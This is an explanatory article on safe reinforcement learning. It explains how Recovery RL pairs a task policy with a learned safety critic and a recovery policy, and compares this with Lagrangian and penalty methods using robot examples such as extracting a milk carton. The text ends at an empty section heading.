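# Separate task and recovery policies in safe reinforcement learning

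## What problem are two policies meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. Safe reinforcement learning covers tasks where some errors do real damage. One design uses two policies, a task policy that chooses actions to raise the score and a recovery policy that takes over when an accident looks likely. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known version and opens with the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge without tipping it over.

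### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At every time step the robot is in a *state*, here the positions of its arm, its gripper and the carton, or a camera image used in their place. It takes an *action*, such as closing the gripper a little or pulling back, and the state then changes, partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, such as 1 on the step when the carton clears the shelf and 0 on all others.

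The agent tries to achieve a high *discounted return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, so a quick extraction is worth more than a slow one. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy. The value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

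*On-policy* learning improves a policy using only data that the policy itself produced. *Off-policy* learning can improve a policy using steps that a different policy or a human operator chose, and the different policy may be an earlier version of the same one. The difference matters when two policies share one robot, because the data available to each will include many steps that the other took.

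### Why learning causes accidents

At first the robot does not know which pulls tip the carton. To learn which actions bring reward, it has to try new ones, and some of those will knock the carton over. Tipping the carton is a *constraint violation*, which means the robot has entered a state that the designer declared unacceptable. The reward defined above does little to discourage tipping, because a spilled carton and an attempt that runs out of time both earn 0.

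Thananjeyan and colleagues note that when a robot spills milk, the carton may break, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put a carton back, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime. Other accidents cannot be reset. Conventional algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails when an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan (2022) writes that many impressive results in reinforcement learning exist only in simulation because of the risk of unsafe manoeuvres during exploration.

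Caution alone does not solve the problem, because a robot that avoids touching the carton never learns to take it out. Without experience of touching cartons, it also has no basis for predicting that a gentle pull is safer than a sharp one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumptions about how the world responds to actions. Those assumptions have to be based on something, such as a simulator, a rough physical model or recorded attempts.

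"Safe" can also describe either the finished policy or the training that produced it. Suppose that the robot trains for 5,000 attempts, tips 400 cartons along the way, and ends with a policy that tips one carton in 10,000. The finished policy is very safe, but the training was not. If it took place in a real kitchen, someone had to clean up 400 spills. In a simulator, the spills would have done no harm, and only the finished policy would matter, assuming that it behaves the same way in front of a real fridge.

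### Writing the limit down

The usual mathematical form for all this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which the literature generally traces to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Beside the reward, the designer defines a cost for each step, for example the amount of milk spilled. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected discounted sum of costs. The problem is then to

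maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit that the designer sets. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for milk and one for force against the shelf. When the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities known, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes, linear programming can solve the problem outright. A robot that works from camera images meets neither condition and has to learn.

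Safe training is a stronger requirement than a safe result. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) write π_k for the policy after the k-th update. The result is safe if the last policy satisfies J_C(π_k) ≤ d. Safe training requires J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k, including the first policy, which has not yet learned anything from the task. Few algorithms have been proven to train safely. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods for learning online under a limit on expected total cost, and credit one with a guarantee that covers training.

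Designers of robots often care less about total cost than about the chance of an accident, and Thananjeyan and colleagues choose their costs accordingly. The cost is 1 in a violating state and 0 everywhere else, and the attempt ends at the first violation. The total cost of an attempt can then only be 0 or 1, and the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is simply the probability that it is 1. The limit on expected cost has become a limit on the probability of violation:

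maximise J(π) subject to P(violation under π) ≤ ε.

The match is exact only if the costs are not discounted. Thananjeyan and colleagues allow a separate discount factor for risk, γ_risk. If it is 0.9, a spill ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 of a spill, so the limit restricts late accidents less than early ones.

A limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of violation also differ if the attempt continues after a violation. Suppose a policy tips the carton in 1% of attempts and then leaves it lying for 20 steps, each with a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.2, while its probability of violation is 0.01. The probability of violation can never exceed the expected number of violating steps, so limiting that number also limits the probability, though often much more strictly than the designer wanted. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its cost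 function on this relation. Over an attempt of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so a policy whose expected total is at most zero has a violation probability of at most δ. A policy can also meet that probability limit with an expected total above zero, so the paper states that the two formulations are not equivalent.

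### An average is not a promise

A limit on expected cost applies to the average cost over chance events and starting positions. A robot that never tips a full carton but tips every nearly empty one still meets a 1% limit on tipping if at most one carton in a hundred is nearly empty. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) say in *RECREG* that the expected-cost approach is often inappropriate in highly safety-critical domains because it does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur.

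A small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much a limit on average damage can differ from a limit on damage in every episode. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and lets it choose again, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within 5, the best policy the paper gives is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but under the second, about a third of episodes end with more than 5 units of damage, and about one in six with 10 or more.

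The stricter requirement is that the limit hold with probability 1, in every attempt, and some researchers require this during training too. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats problems of this type and cites planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. In the notation above, the requirement corresponds to ε = 0 with no discount on risk. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under such constraints usually earn less reward. If the gripper sometimes slips at random, there may be no policy that takes out the carton and meets the requirement. Recovery RL therefore permits a small probability of violation, and its results are "safe" in that sense.

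### One policy that weighs both

The most direct way to make an agent respect a limit is to put safety into the reward. A *single-policy method* trains one policy on reward and safety together. In the simplest version, a fixed penalty, the agent learns from R − λC instead of R, where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is a number that the designer picks. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so if both use the same discount factor, they combine into one objective that any standard algorithm can train on. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason why expected-cost limits are popular.

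The penalty λ is hard to choose. Suppose the robot can pull fast or slowly. A fast pull gets the carton out in 90% of attempts and tips it in 10%. A slow pull gets it out in 70%, tips it in 1% and otherwise runs out of time. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the fast pull scores 0.9 − 0.1λ and the slow pull 0.7 − 0.01λ, so the slow pull scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.2. A designer who wants spills in at most 5% of attempts cannot calculate that threshold from the 5% limit alone, because it depends on success and spill rates that nobody knows before the robot has learned.

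The *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty automatically. It replaces the constrained problem with the single expression

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and alternates two updates. One changes the policy so that the expression rises. The other raises the multiplier λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. λ thus acts as a penalty coefficient that the algorithm learns. Under suitable assumptions the procedure converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and Stooke and colleagues cite a benchmark comparison in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as or better than a more elaborate competitor.

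But the policy often breaks the limit on the way there. In the carton example with d = 0.05, a robot that starts with the fast pull spills too often, so λ climbs. Once λ passes 2.2, the slow pull becomes the better choice and the spill rate drops to 1%. That is under the limit, so λ falls, and the fast pull returns when λ drops below 2.2. Real policies change more gradually, but Stooke and colleagues found the same cycle in deep reinforcement learning. They attribute it to delay, since the multiplier accumulates past breaches and therefore responds late and then overshoots. They add that the convergence proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

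Their remedy is based on the PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering. It makes λ also respond to the current size of the breach and its rate of change, and in their tests on simulated robots this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) suggests that the method needs careful tuning. On one simulated task, the PID version's violation rate was about 51% with the gain on the rate-of-change term set to 1, and 99.8% with the gain set to 0.001. On a second task, the rate stayed above 99% at all three settings tried. The paper proposes a competing controller and these results cover only two tasks, so they are better evidence of the PID method's sensitivity to tuning than of its performance when well tuned.

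### Two policies and a switch

Goodall and Belardinelli sort safe reinforcement learning into methods that build safety into the learning objective, as the penalty and the multiplier do, and methods that override the agent's actions from outside. The two-policy design belongs to the second group. The task policy trains on reward alone, while the recovery policy trains to make violations unlikely. Before each step, a switching rule estimates how likely a violation becomes if the robot takes the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead, and that step is an *intervention*. For example, if the task policy proposes a sharp pull and the estimated risk is too high, the recovery policy might ease the carton back onto the shelf before the task policy tries again. The *composite policy*, which consists of both policies and the switching rule,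 controls the arm. Control engineers had built such switches before, typically with a known model of the system. Recovery RL instead learns the risk estimate and the recovery policy from data, starting with *offline data*, a set of recorded steps that includes deliberate violations, so that the robot has some information about spills before its first attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that the separation makes reward and safety easier to balance than they are within one objective, although the task policy then has to learn while the recovery policy sometimes overrides it.

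## How does Recovery RL choose and train its two policies?

Recovery RL learns first from the offline data and then while the robot practises the task. A learned function called the *safety critic* estimates the risk used in the switching rule, and the recovery policy is trained to minimise the same estimate.

### Recorded accidents

The offline data consist of *transitions*, each of which records the state, the action, the next state and a label for constraint violations at one step. Thananjeyan and colleagues cause violations on purpose. In their navigation tasks, where a point moves across a plane and must not hit anything, they place the point at random positions and steer it into the nearest obstacle. They also built Object Extraction, a simulated task similar to the milk-carton problem, in which a gripper has to lift a red block out from among other blocks. A violation occurs when any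 block tilts by 15 degrees or more. To collect data, they use a simple controller to guide the gripper towards the red block and add random noise to its commands once the gripper is close, so that it often knocks something over.

Most of the recorded transitions are harmless. The data for Object Extraction contain 20,000 transitions, 363 of which include a violating state. The data for Maze, a navigation task with walls, contain 10,000 transitions, 1,163 of which include one. The recordings don't have to show the task succeeding, so data from other tasks in the same environment would also work. In an earlier preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a supervised demonstration in which a person gently tips over a glass, so that the robot doesn't have to learn about glasses by knocking one off the table.

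### The safety critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, developed the safety critic that Recovery RL uses. It is a value function of the same kind as Q(s, a), with violations in place of rewards, and it satisfies the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if s is a violating state and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the robot takes there. E is the average over random outcomes and the actions the policy might choose. As before, γ_risk is the discount factor for risk.

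In a violating state, the second term is zero and the value is 1. In any other state, the first term is zero and the value is γ_risk times the average value one step later. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8, and a sharp pull tips the carton half the time and otherwise leaves it in a position where the next action has a value of 0.1. The pull then has a value of 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.44.

The factor (1 − c) is there because an attempt ends at its first violation, just as a spill would stop a real robot. The total cost of an attempt therefore never exceeds 1, and neither does the value.

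Under this rule, the task reward does not discourage the task policy from toppling a block in Object Extraction. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the end of an attempt as a move into a harmless state where the robot stays and collects a reward of zero. Before that, the reward is −1 on every step until the gripper lifts the block. Toppling a block early therefore earns a higher return than a longer attempt that also fails, and only the critic and the recovery policy serve to prevent it.

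The critic is a neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1. For each stored transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation from its current estimates, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. At first the network learns only that violating states have a value of 1. Then the values of actions that lead straight into such states rise towards γ_risk, the values of actions one step earlier rise towards γ_risk², and so on. The critic can therefore signal danger several steps before a violation, even though only the violation itself is labelled.

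The algorithm uses two standard precautions to stabilize this process. It computes the right-hand side with a slowly changing copy of the network, so that the target does not change abruptly with every update. It also trains two critics and uses the higher of their estimates, which is the more cautious choice.

### The risk of which policy?

The equation averages over the next action a′, so the value depends on the policy that chooses a′. Recovery RL uses the composite policy. Q_risk(s, a) is therefore the discounted chance of a violation if the robot takes action a now and then follows the current task policy, recovery policy and switch. Thananjeyan and colleagues reason that the task policy never controls the robot without the switch, so the critic should learn from what the composite policy does.

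Srinivasan and colleagues give a further reason. A critic that learns from the actions of every policy the robot has ever used, including the random ones at the start, can overestimate risk. It may rate a cautious action as dangerous because a reckless one usually followed it. Their method, SQRL, has no recovery policy. It draws several candidate actions from a single policy, discards those above the risk threshold, and takes the least risky one if none passes. In theory, the critic estimates the risk of this filtered policy. According to their appendix, though, their code draws a′ from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic rated most actions as likely to fail and filtering would have rejected many safe ones.

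Measuring the risk of the composite policy also makes the definitions circular. The critic determines when the recovery policy acts, and therefore what the composite policy does, but it is also supposed to predict the results. Recovery RL updates all the parts together instead of solving for a critic and policy that are consistent with each other, so the critic always lags somewhat behind the policy it evaluates.

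Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this circularity with a critic that estimates the chance of a violation if the robot takes the proposed action and the recovery policy alone controls it afterwards. Suppose that after some pull, the chance of a spill is 10% if the recovery policy keeps control, but 35% if the task policy can take further risks. With a threshold of 30% and no discounting, Recovery RL blocks the pull, while Goodall and Belardinelli's method allows it. They argue that Recovery RL therefore intervenes more than it has to. Their objection is sound if the recovery policy is as good as their critic estimates, but allowing the pull also means relying on later checks to stop the task policy in time.

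### Two kinds of recovery policy

The recovery policy looks for actions with a low Q_risk, and Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of it.

*Model-free* recovery uses a neural network that maps each state directly to one action. Recovery RL trains this network with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard off-policy algorithm. DDPG normally adjusts a network to increase estimated future reward, but here it adjusts the network to reduce the safety critic's estimate of future risk. It calculates how a slight change in the action would change that estimate, then shifts the network's action in the direction of lower risk. If withdrawing the gripper a little more slowly would cut the estimate from 0.42 to 0.38, the network shifts towards a slower withdrawal. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose DDPG because they did not want the recovery policy to explore widely.

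*Model-based* recovery also learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. When the recovery policy has to act, a planner generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the critic's values along the way:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+H}, a_{t+H}).

The hats mark predicted states, and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The robot executes only the first action of the sequence with the lowest total. If the next step also needs an intervention, the planner starts again from the state the robot actually reached. This method is called *model predictive control*.

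For tasks with few state variables, Thananjeyan and colleagues use an existing planner named PETS, whose dynamics model consists of five neural networks. The planner scores 400 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 40, and draws new candidates around them, repeating this for five rounds. Each score is a sum that can include the same predicted accident several times and can exceed 1, so it is useful for ranking plans but is not a probability. The planner looks 5 steps ahead in the Navigation 1 task and 15 in Maze. When the robot works from camera images, another network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the dynamics model predicts those numbers.

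The two versions respond differently to mistakes in the critic. If the critic wrongly assigns a low value to one movement beside the shelf, training pushes the model-free policy towards that movement. The planner also adds the values of the states that follow, and if those are high, the planner is less likely to choose it. Thananjeyan and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of robustness is why model-based recovery worked better in Object Extraction. However, the planner needs more computation at each intervention, and its dynamics model can be wrong too.

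In both versions, the recovery policy only has to reach some nearby state from which the robot can continue at an acceptable risk, rather than a particular place. With the carton, this might mean setting it upright a few centimetres back, without withdrawing the arm from the fridge. Earlier researchers had trained *reset policies*, which return a robot to its starting position, but Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full reset impractical or inefficient in many tasks.

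The two versions also differ in how they train on the offline data. In the model-free version, the algorithm uses each batch of transitions to update the critic and then the recovery policy, for 10,000 updates. In the model-based version, it fits the dynamics model to the data and trains the critic separately.

### From proposal to action

The task policy learns by *soft actor-critic*, an off-policy algorithm that rewards high returns and variety in the policy's actions. It therefore explores a lot, which the recovery policy should not do. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that any reinforcement-learning algorithm could replace soft actor-critic. Because exploration is difficult in Object Extraction, they give the task policy 1,000 transitions from successful lifts before it starts learning that task. In the simpler tasks, it starts without such data.

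The risk threshold ε divides all pairs of states and actions into two sets:

safe set = all (s, a) with Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε,

recovery set = all (s, a) with Q_risk(s, a) > ε.

With a_task for the task policy's proposal and a_rec for the recovery policy's action, the switching rule is

a = a_task if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a = a_rec otherwise.

The algorithm applies this test only to the task policy's action. It does not check a_rec against the threshold or compare it with the action it replaces, so a badly trained recovery policy can substitute a worse action. An intervention has no minimum length. The task policy proposes a new action on the next step and regains control if that action passes.

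In the Maze task, a point must reach a goal that lies beyond walls, and the reward depends on its straight-line distance to the goal. According to the project page of Thananjeyan and colleagues, the early task policy repeatedly heads straight for the goal and the recovery policy turns the point back at the wall, so it bounces back and forth. Later in training, the point reaches the goal with occasional interventions, and by the end it needs very few.

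Recovery RL lets the task policy act when the critic's risk estimate is low, even if the critic has hardly any data on the proposed action. In *SEVI* (2026), a variant for physical robots, the recovery policy also takes over when the critic has too little support for its estimate. The task policy regains control only when its proposed actions satisfy limits on both risk and uncertainty.

### Why the switch tests the action

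A simpler switch would test only the state, activating the recovery policy whenever V_risk(s), the average risk from state s under the current policy, exceeded ε. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered this variant but preferred to test the action, because they can then replace an unsafe action before the robot takes it. A switch that tests only the state can activate the recovery policy only after the robot has reached an unsafe state.

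For the carton at the edge of the shelf, a gentle pull might have a risk of 0.05 and a sharp pull a risk of 0.6. If the task policy proposes gentle pulls nine times in ten, the average risk of the state is 0.105. With ε at 0.3, a test of the state's average risk allows every pull, including the occasional sharp one. If the task policy instead proposes sharp pulls nine times in ten, the average is 0.545, and the same test blocks even the gentle pulls. A test of each action's risk allows gentle pulls and blocks sharp ones, whatever the proportions.

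The pretrained critics in the navigation tasks do distinguish between actions taken from the same place. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critics' values around walls and obstacles, moving down from just above a wall had a higher estimated risk than moving up. They also describe a variant that uses the dynamics model to check whether the states and actions one or more steps ahead are still in the safe set. The standard algorithm uses only the critic to estimate future risk.

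### Two records of each step

The algorithm keeps two *buffers*, or stores of past transitions. The task buffer starts empty, while the recovery buffer starts with the offline data. After every step, the algorithm adds one record to each:

task buffer: (s, a_task, s′, r),

recovery buffer: (s, a, s′, c).

Here r is the reward and a is the action the robot executed. On most steps a and a_task are the same, but they differ during an intervention. Suppose the task policy proposes a sharp pull and the recovery policy eases the carton back instead. The recovery buffer then records that the robot eased the carton back and nothing tipped. The task buffer records a sharp pull, after which the carton was back on the shelf and the reward was 0. Recording the proposed action in place of the executed one is called *action relabelling*, and it lets the task policy learn what follows when it proposes a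 sharp pull.

The critic must be trained on the action that was actually executed. If the recovery buffer also contained the relabelled version, every successful rescue would train the critic to rate sharp pulls as safe. It would then begin to allow them, and the carton would tip.

Training continues throughout practice. After each step, the algorithm updates the safety critic and the model-free recovery policy on the same batch of 1,000 transitions. The task policy learns from its own buffer. In the model-based version, the algorithm trains the dynamics model for five passes through its data at the end of each attempt. The recovery buffer contains the deliberate accidents from the start, so the critic can keep learning from them even when practice produces few new ones.

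It is debatable whether the recovery policy should keep learning during practice. New data help when the robot reaches states missing from the recorded data. But *SEVI* calls online learning of recovery undesirable on physical robots, because the robot needs recovery actions close to failure, where trying out an action can damage it or force a person to step in. *SEVI* instead trains its recovery policy on a recorded dataset of corrections and penalizes it for deviating from them.

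### What the threshold means

A risk threshold of 0.3 sounds like a 30% chance of an accident. Because of the discount it means something else. Write p_k for the probability that the first violation comes exactly k steps after the present one. For a state that is not itself violating, the critic's value, if it is accurate, is

Q_risk = γ_risk · p₁ + γ_risk² · p₂ + γ_risk³ · p₃ + …

A violation that is certain to happen in k steps therefore has a value of γ_risk^k. In Navigation 1, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and ε to 0.3. The values for one to six steps are 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, so the recovery policy acts if the violation is five or fewer steps away. At six steps the task policy keeps control, although the violation is just as certain. In Maze, γ_risk is 0.5 and ε is 0.15. The values for one to three steps are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125, so the recovery policy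 acts only at two steps or fewer.

An uncertain violation k steps ahead triggers an intervention only if its probability exceeds ε/γ_risk^k. For one step ahead in Navigation 1, this threshold is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The table gives the corresponding figures for several of the tasks. The last row is for a surgical robot that has to move its arm around obstacles using camera images.

| Task | γ_risk | ε | Longest warning of a certain violation | Probability needed, one step ahead | Probability needed, two steps ahead |
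|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps | 0.375 | 0.47 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Object Extraction, model-based recovery | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Obstacle avoidance on the robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The threshold thus combines the probability of a violation with the time left before it. The ε of Navigation 1 is twice that of Maze, but Navigation 1 tolerates only slightly more risk on the next step and less risk two steps ahead. The total probability of a violation can also exceed ε. For example, if an action in Navigation 1 carries a 20% chance of a violation on the next step and a further 30% chance four steps ahead, its value is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. This is below ε, so the robot executes the action even though the total chance of a violation is 50%.

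The critic measures the risk of the composite policy, so these figures refer to violations that would happen despite later interventions. Suppose the robot is heading for a wall five steps away and the recovery policy can reliably stop it at the last moment. An accurate critic gives the approach a value near 0, so the task policy continues. The value jumps only for an action that would leave the recovery policy unable to stop the robot in time. If the switch rejects that action, the recovery policy takes over while it can still succeed.

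If the discount is too steep, the recovery policy can take over too late. For example, an arm may be so heavy that one more push towards the wall makes a collision unavoidable four steps later. With the Maze settings, the push has a value of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.15, so the robot executes it. The critic's value passes the threshold only when the wall is two steps away, and by then the recovery policy can no longer prevent the collision. With the Navigation 1 settings, the same push has a value of 0.41, and the recovery policy takes over in time. If γ_risk is below ε, even a certain collision on the next step has a value under the threshold, so the switch never rejects any action.

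A γ_risk close to 1 causes the opposite problem. With γ_risk at 0.99 and ε at 0.3, the recovery policy reacts to a certain violation up to 119 steps away, or to a 50% chance of one 50 steps away. Early in practice, when many attempts would end badly, the critic may then reject nearly every action the task policy proposes. The values also become harder to tell apart. At 0.99, a certain collision has a value of 0.99 one step away and 0.90 ten steps away, so a modest error in the estimates hides the difference. At 0.8, the values are 0.80 and 0.11. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this in their plots of the navigation tasks. As they raised γ_risk, high values spread outwards from the obstacles, which at first gave earlier warning, but at the highest setting safe and unsafe states were difficult to distinguish.

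The right discount depends on how quickly the robot gets into danger and how quickly it can recover. *Bresa* (2025), which uses the same switch for robotic tasks with a lot of physical contact, gives the critic its own discount factor because risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does. Srinivasan and colleagues treat γ_risk and ε as task-specific and recommend tuning them during pretraining, because trying out values on the real task would be unsafe.

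With the discount fixed, the threshold ε controls how cautious the agent is. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the shortest route to a goal crosses a narrow bridge between two lava pits and random noise disturbs every movement. The agent took the longer route when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. But the threshold has to be chosen carefully. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared a critic of this type with the correct answer for a simple system, a mass that the controller can only accelerate or brake. The critic captured most of the safe states, but how well it separated safe from unsafe states depended heavily on the threshold.

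Goodall and Belardinelli remove the discount from the risk estimate. They train their recovery policy with a cost that is the same whether a violation comes early or late, so their threshold applies to probability alone. When the agent has to learn how its environment behaves, it estimates the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. The designer then sets the acceptable probability and the number of steps separately.

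## Why can the split help, and when does it cost reward?

A single-policy method has to find one set of network weights that serves both reward and safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue for two policies because conflict between these aims can make the learned policy worse, and because a robot that learns about danger only while it practises must have many accidents first. Other researchers add practical reasons, such as reusing one recovery policy for several tasks. These arguments vary in strength. Switching policies based only on risk can also lose reward unnecessarily.

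### Two gradients in one network

A neural network learns through small changes to its weights, and the *gradient* of the expected return is the direction of change that raises the return fastest. The expected cost has its own gradient. In a network with two weights, the reward gradient might be (3, 1) and the cost gradient (2, −1). A small step changes the return or the cost in proportion to the step times that quantity's gradient, summed over the weights. A step along the reward gradient then raises the return by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 units and the cost by 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 units. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a gradient conflict when a step that raises reward near the limit also raises cost.

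With a penalty λ, the network moves along the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, so λ sets how each update trades return against cost. For example, if the reward gradient is (3, 1) and the cost gradient is (2, −1), then λ = 1 gives the step (1, 2), which to first order raises the return by 5 and leaves the cost unchanged. With λ = 3, the step is (−3, 4), which lowers the cost by 10 but also lowers the return by 5.

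In Recovery RL, the task network is trained only to increase reward, and the recovery network only to reduce risk. These goals still conflict wherever the most rewarding action is dangerous. In those cases, the switch between the networks resolves the conflict at run time, always by selecting the recovery network's action.

Other methods address the conflict without a second policy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) compares the direction that improves reward with the direction that improves safety, and treats them as conflicting if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. In the example above, the two directions are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and the angle is 135 degrees. The method then combines them into one step for a single policy. Its guarantee of steady improvement holds only for convex objectives, which neural networks generally don't have. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained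 Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves the conflict earlier, when the agent chooses which actions to explore.

### Penalties depend on the scale of the reward

Suppose action A brings an average reward of 10 with a violation probability of 0.1, and action B brings 6 with no risk. With a fixed penalty λ per violation, A scores 10 − 0.1λ and B scores 6, so the agent prefers B only if λ is above 40. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the task is unchanged, but A now scores 100 − 0.1λ and B scores 60, so λ has to be above 400. With a penalty of 100, the agent would choose B before the change and A after it. A risk threshold of 0.05 rules out A in both cases, because the probability of a violation is still 0.1.

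The Lagrangian method adjusts λ automatically, but it takes longer to reach 400 than to reach 40. Suppose the limit is 0.05, λ starts at 0, and after each attempt it changes by the cost of that attempt minus the limit. While the agent keeps choosing A, λ rises by 0.05 per attempt on average. It reaches 40 after about 800 attempts, 80 of which end in a violation. With the larger rewards, λ must reach 400, which takes about 8,000 attempts and 800 violations. Larger changes to λ would shorten this, but the designer would then have to match their size to the rewards. Stooke and colleagues propose a Lagrangian method whose learning does not depend on the relative scales of reward and cost. The scale problem therefore affects fixed penalties and the basic Lagrangian method, but not every single-policy method.

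In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found that the best multiplier also depends heavily on the task. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks. They also compared the basic automatic update with the PID version, and neither was consistently better. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the basic update ended with an average cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6, while the PID version had a return of 22.3 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 27.5. On another task with a limit of 25, both stayed within the limit and the PID version had a higher return.

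*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar spread across five environments, with eight penalties tested in each. The agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return at penalties up to 1 in one environment, up to 10 in two, and up to 30 in the other two.

Recovery RL has no λ, but the designer still has to choose the threshold ε and the risk discount γ_risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in Object Extraction. The results of three penalty-based methods varied considerably with λ, while Recovery RL had relatively few violations over a range of ε when γ_risk was fixed. This suggests that ε is easier to set than λ once the designer has found a suitable γ_risk, but the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers had already tuned γ_risk for Recovery RL.

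### Learning safety first, and perhaps only once

With separate policies, the robot can learn to avoid accidents before it knows anything about the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of Recovery RL in the Object Extraction task. Performance fell a lot when the critic and the recovery policy started untrained, but much less when both trained beforehand and then stopped learning. The method also worked well with only 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. If the proportion of violating states was the same, the smaller set contained about 18 of them.

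Single-policy methods can use a pretrained critic too, and Thananjeyan and colleagues gave one to most of the methods they compared. But if the critic affects behaviour only through the training objective, the policy needs many updates before it reflects the critic's risk estimates, and the robot is acting in the meantime. A switch between policies can use the critic to reject a dangerous action on the first step. SQRL, which filters the actions of a single policy, has part of this advantage. The recovery policy adds a trained alternative for when every action the task policy is likely to propose is dangerous.

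A recovery policy may also be useful for more than one task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. It points out that a designer needs to compute the filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the unacceptable states and the effects of actions stay the same. Similarly, a recovery policy that steadies milk cartons could help both a robot that takes cartons out and one that moves them to another shelf, but it might fail with a tall glass bottle, which tips differently. A policy trained on reward minus a penalty can't be reused this way, because its weights combine the old task with safety.

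Recovery RL's critic is harder to reuse with a new task policy because it estimates the risk of the composite policy. If the new task policy takes more chances, the critic may underestimate the risk until it has learned from the new behaviour. Goodall and Belardinelli's critic doesn't have this problem, because it estimates the risk when only the recovery policy acts after the proposed action.

Another argument for separation is that any standard algorithm can train the task policy. The convenience is modest because adding a multiplier to standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic also takes relatively little new code, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, *SafeExplorer* (2026) warns that an on-policy algorithm makes biased updates if it treats the recovery policy's steps as the task policy's own.

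### What a threshold cannot weigh

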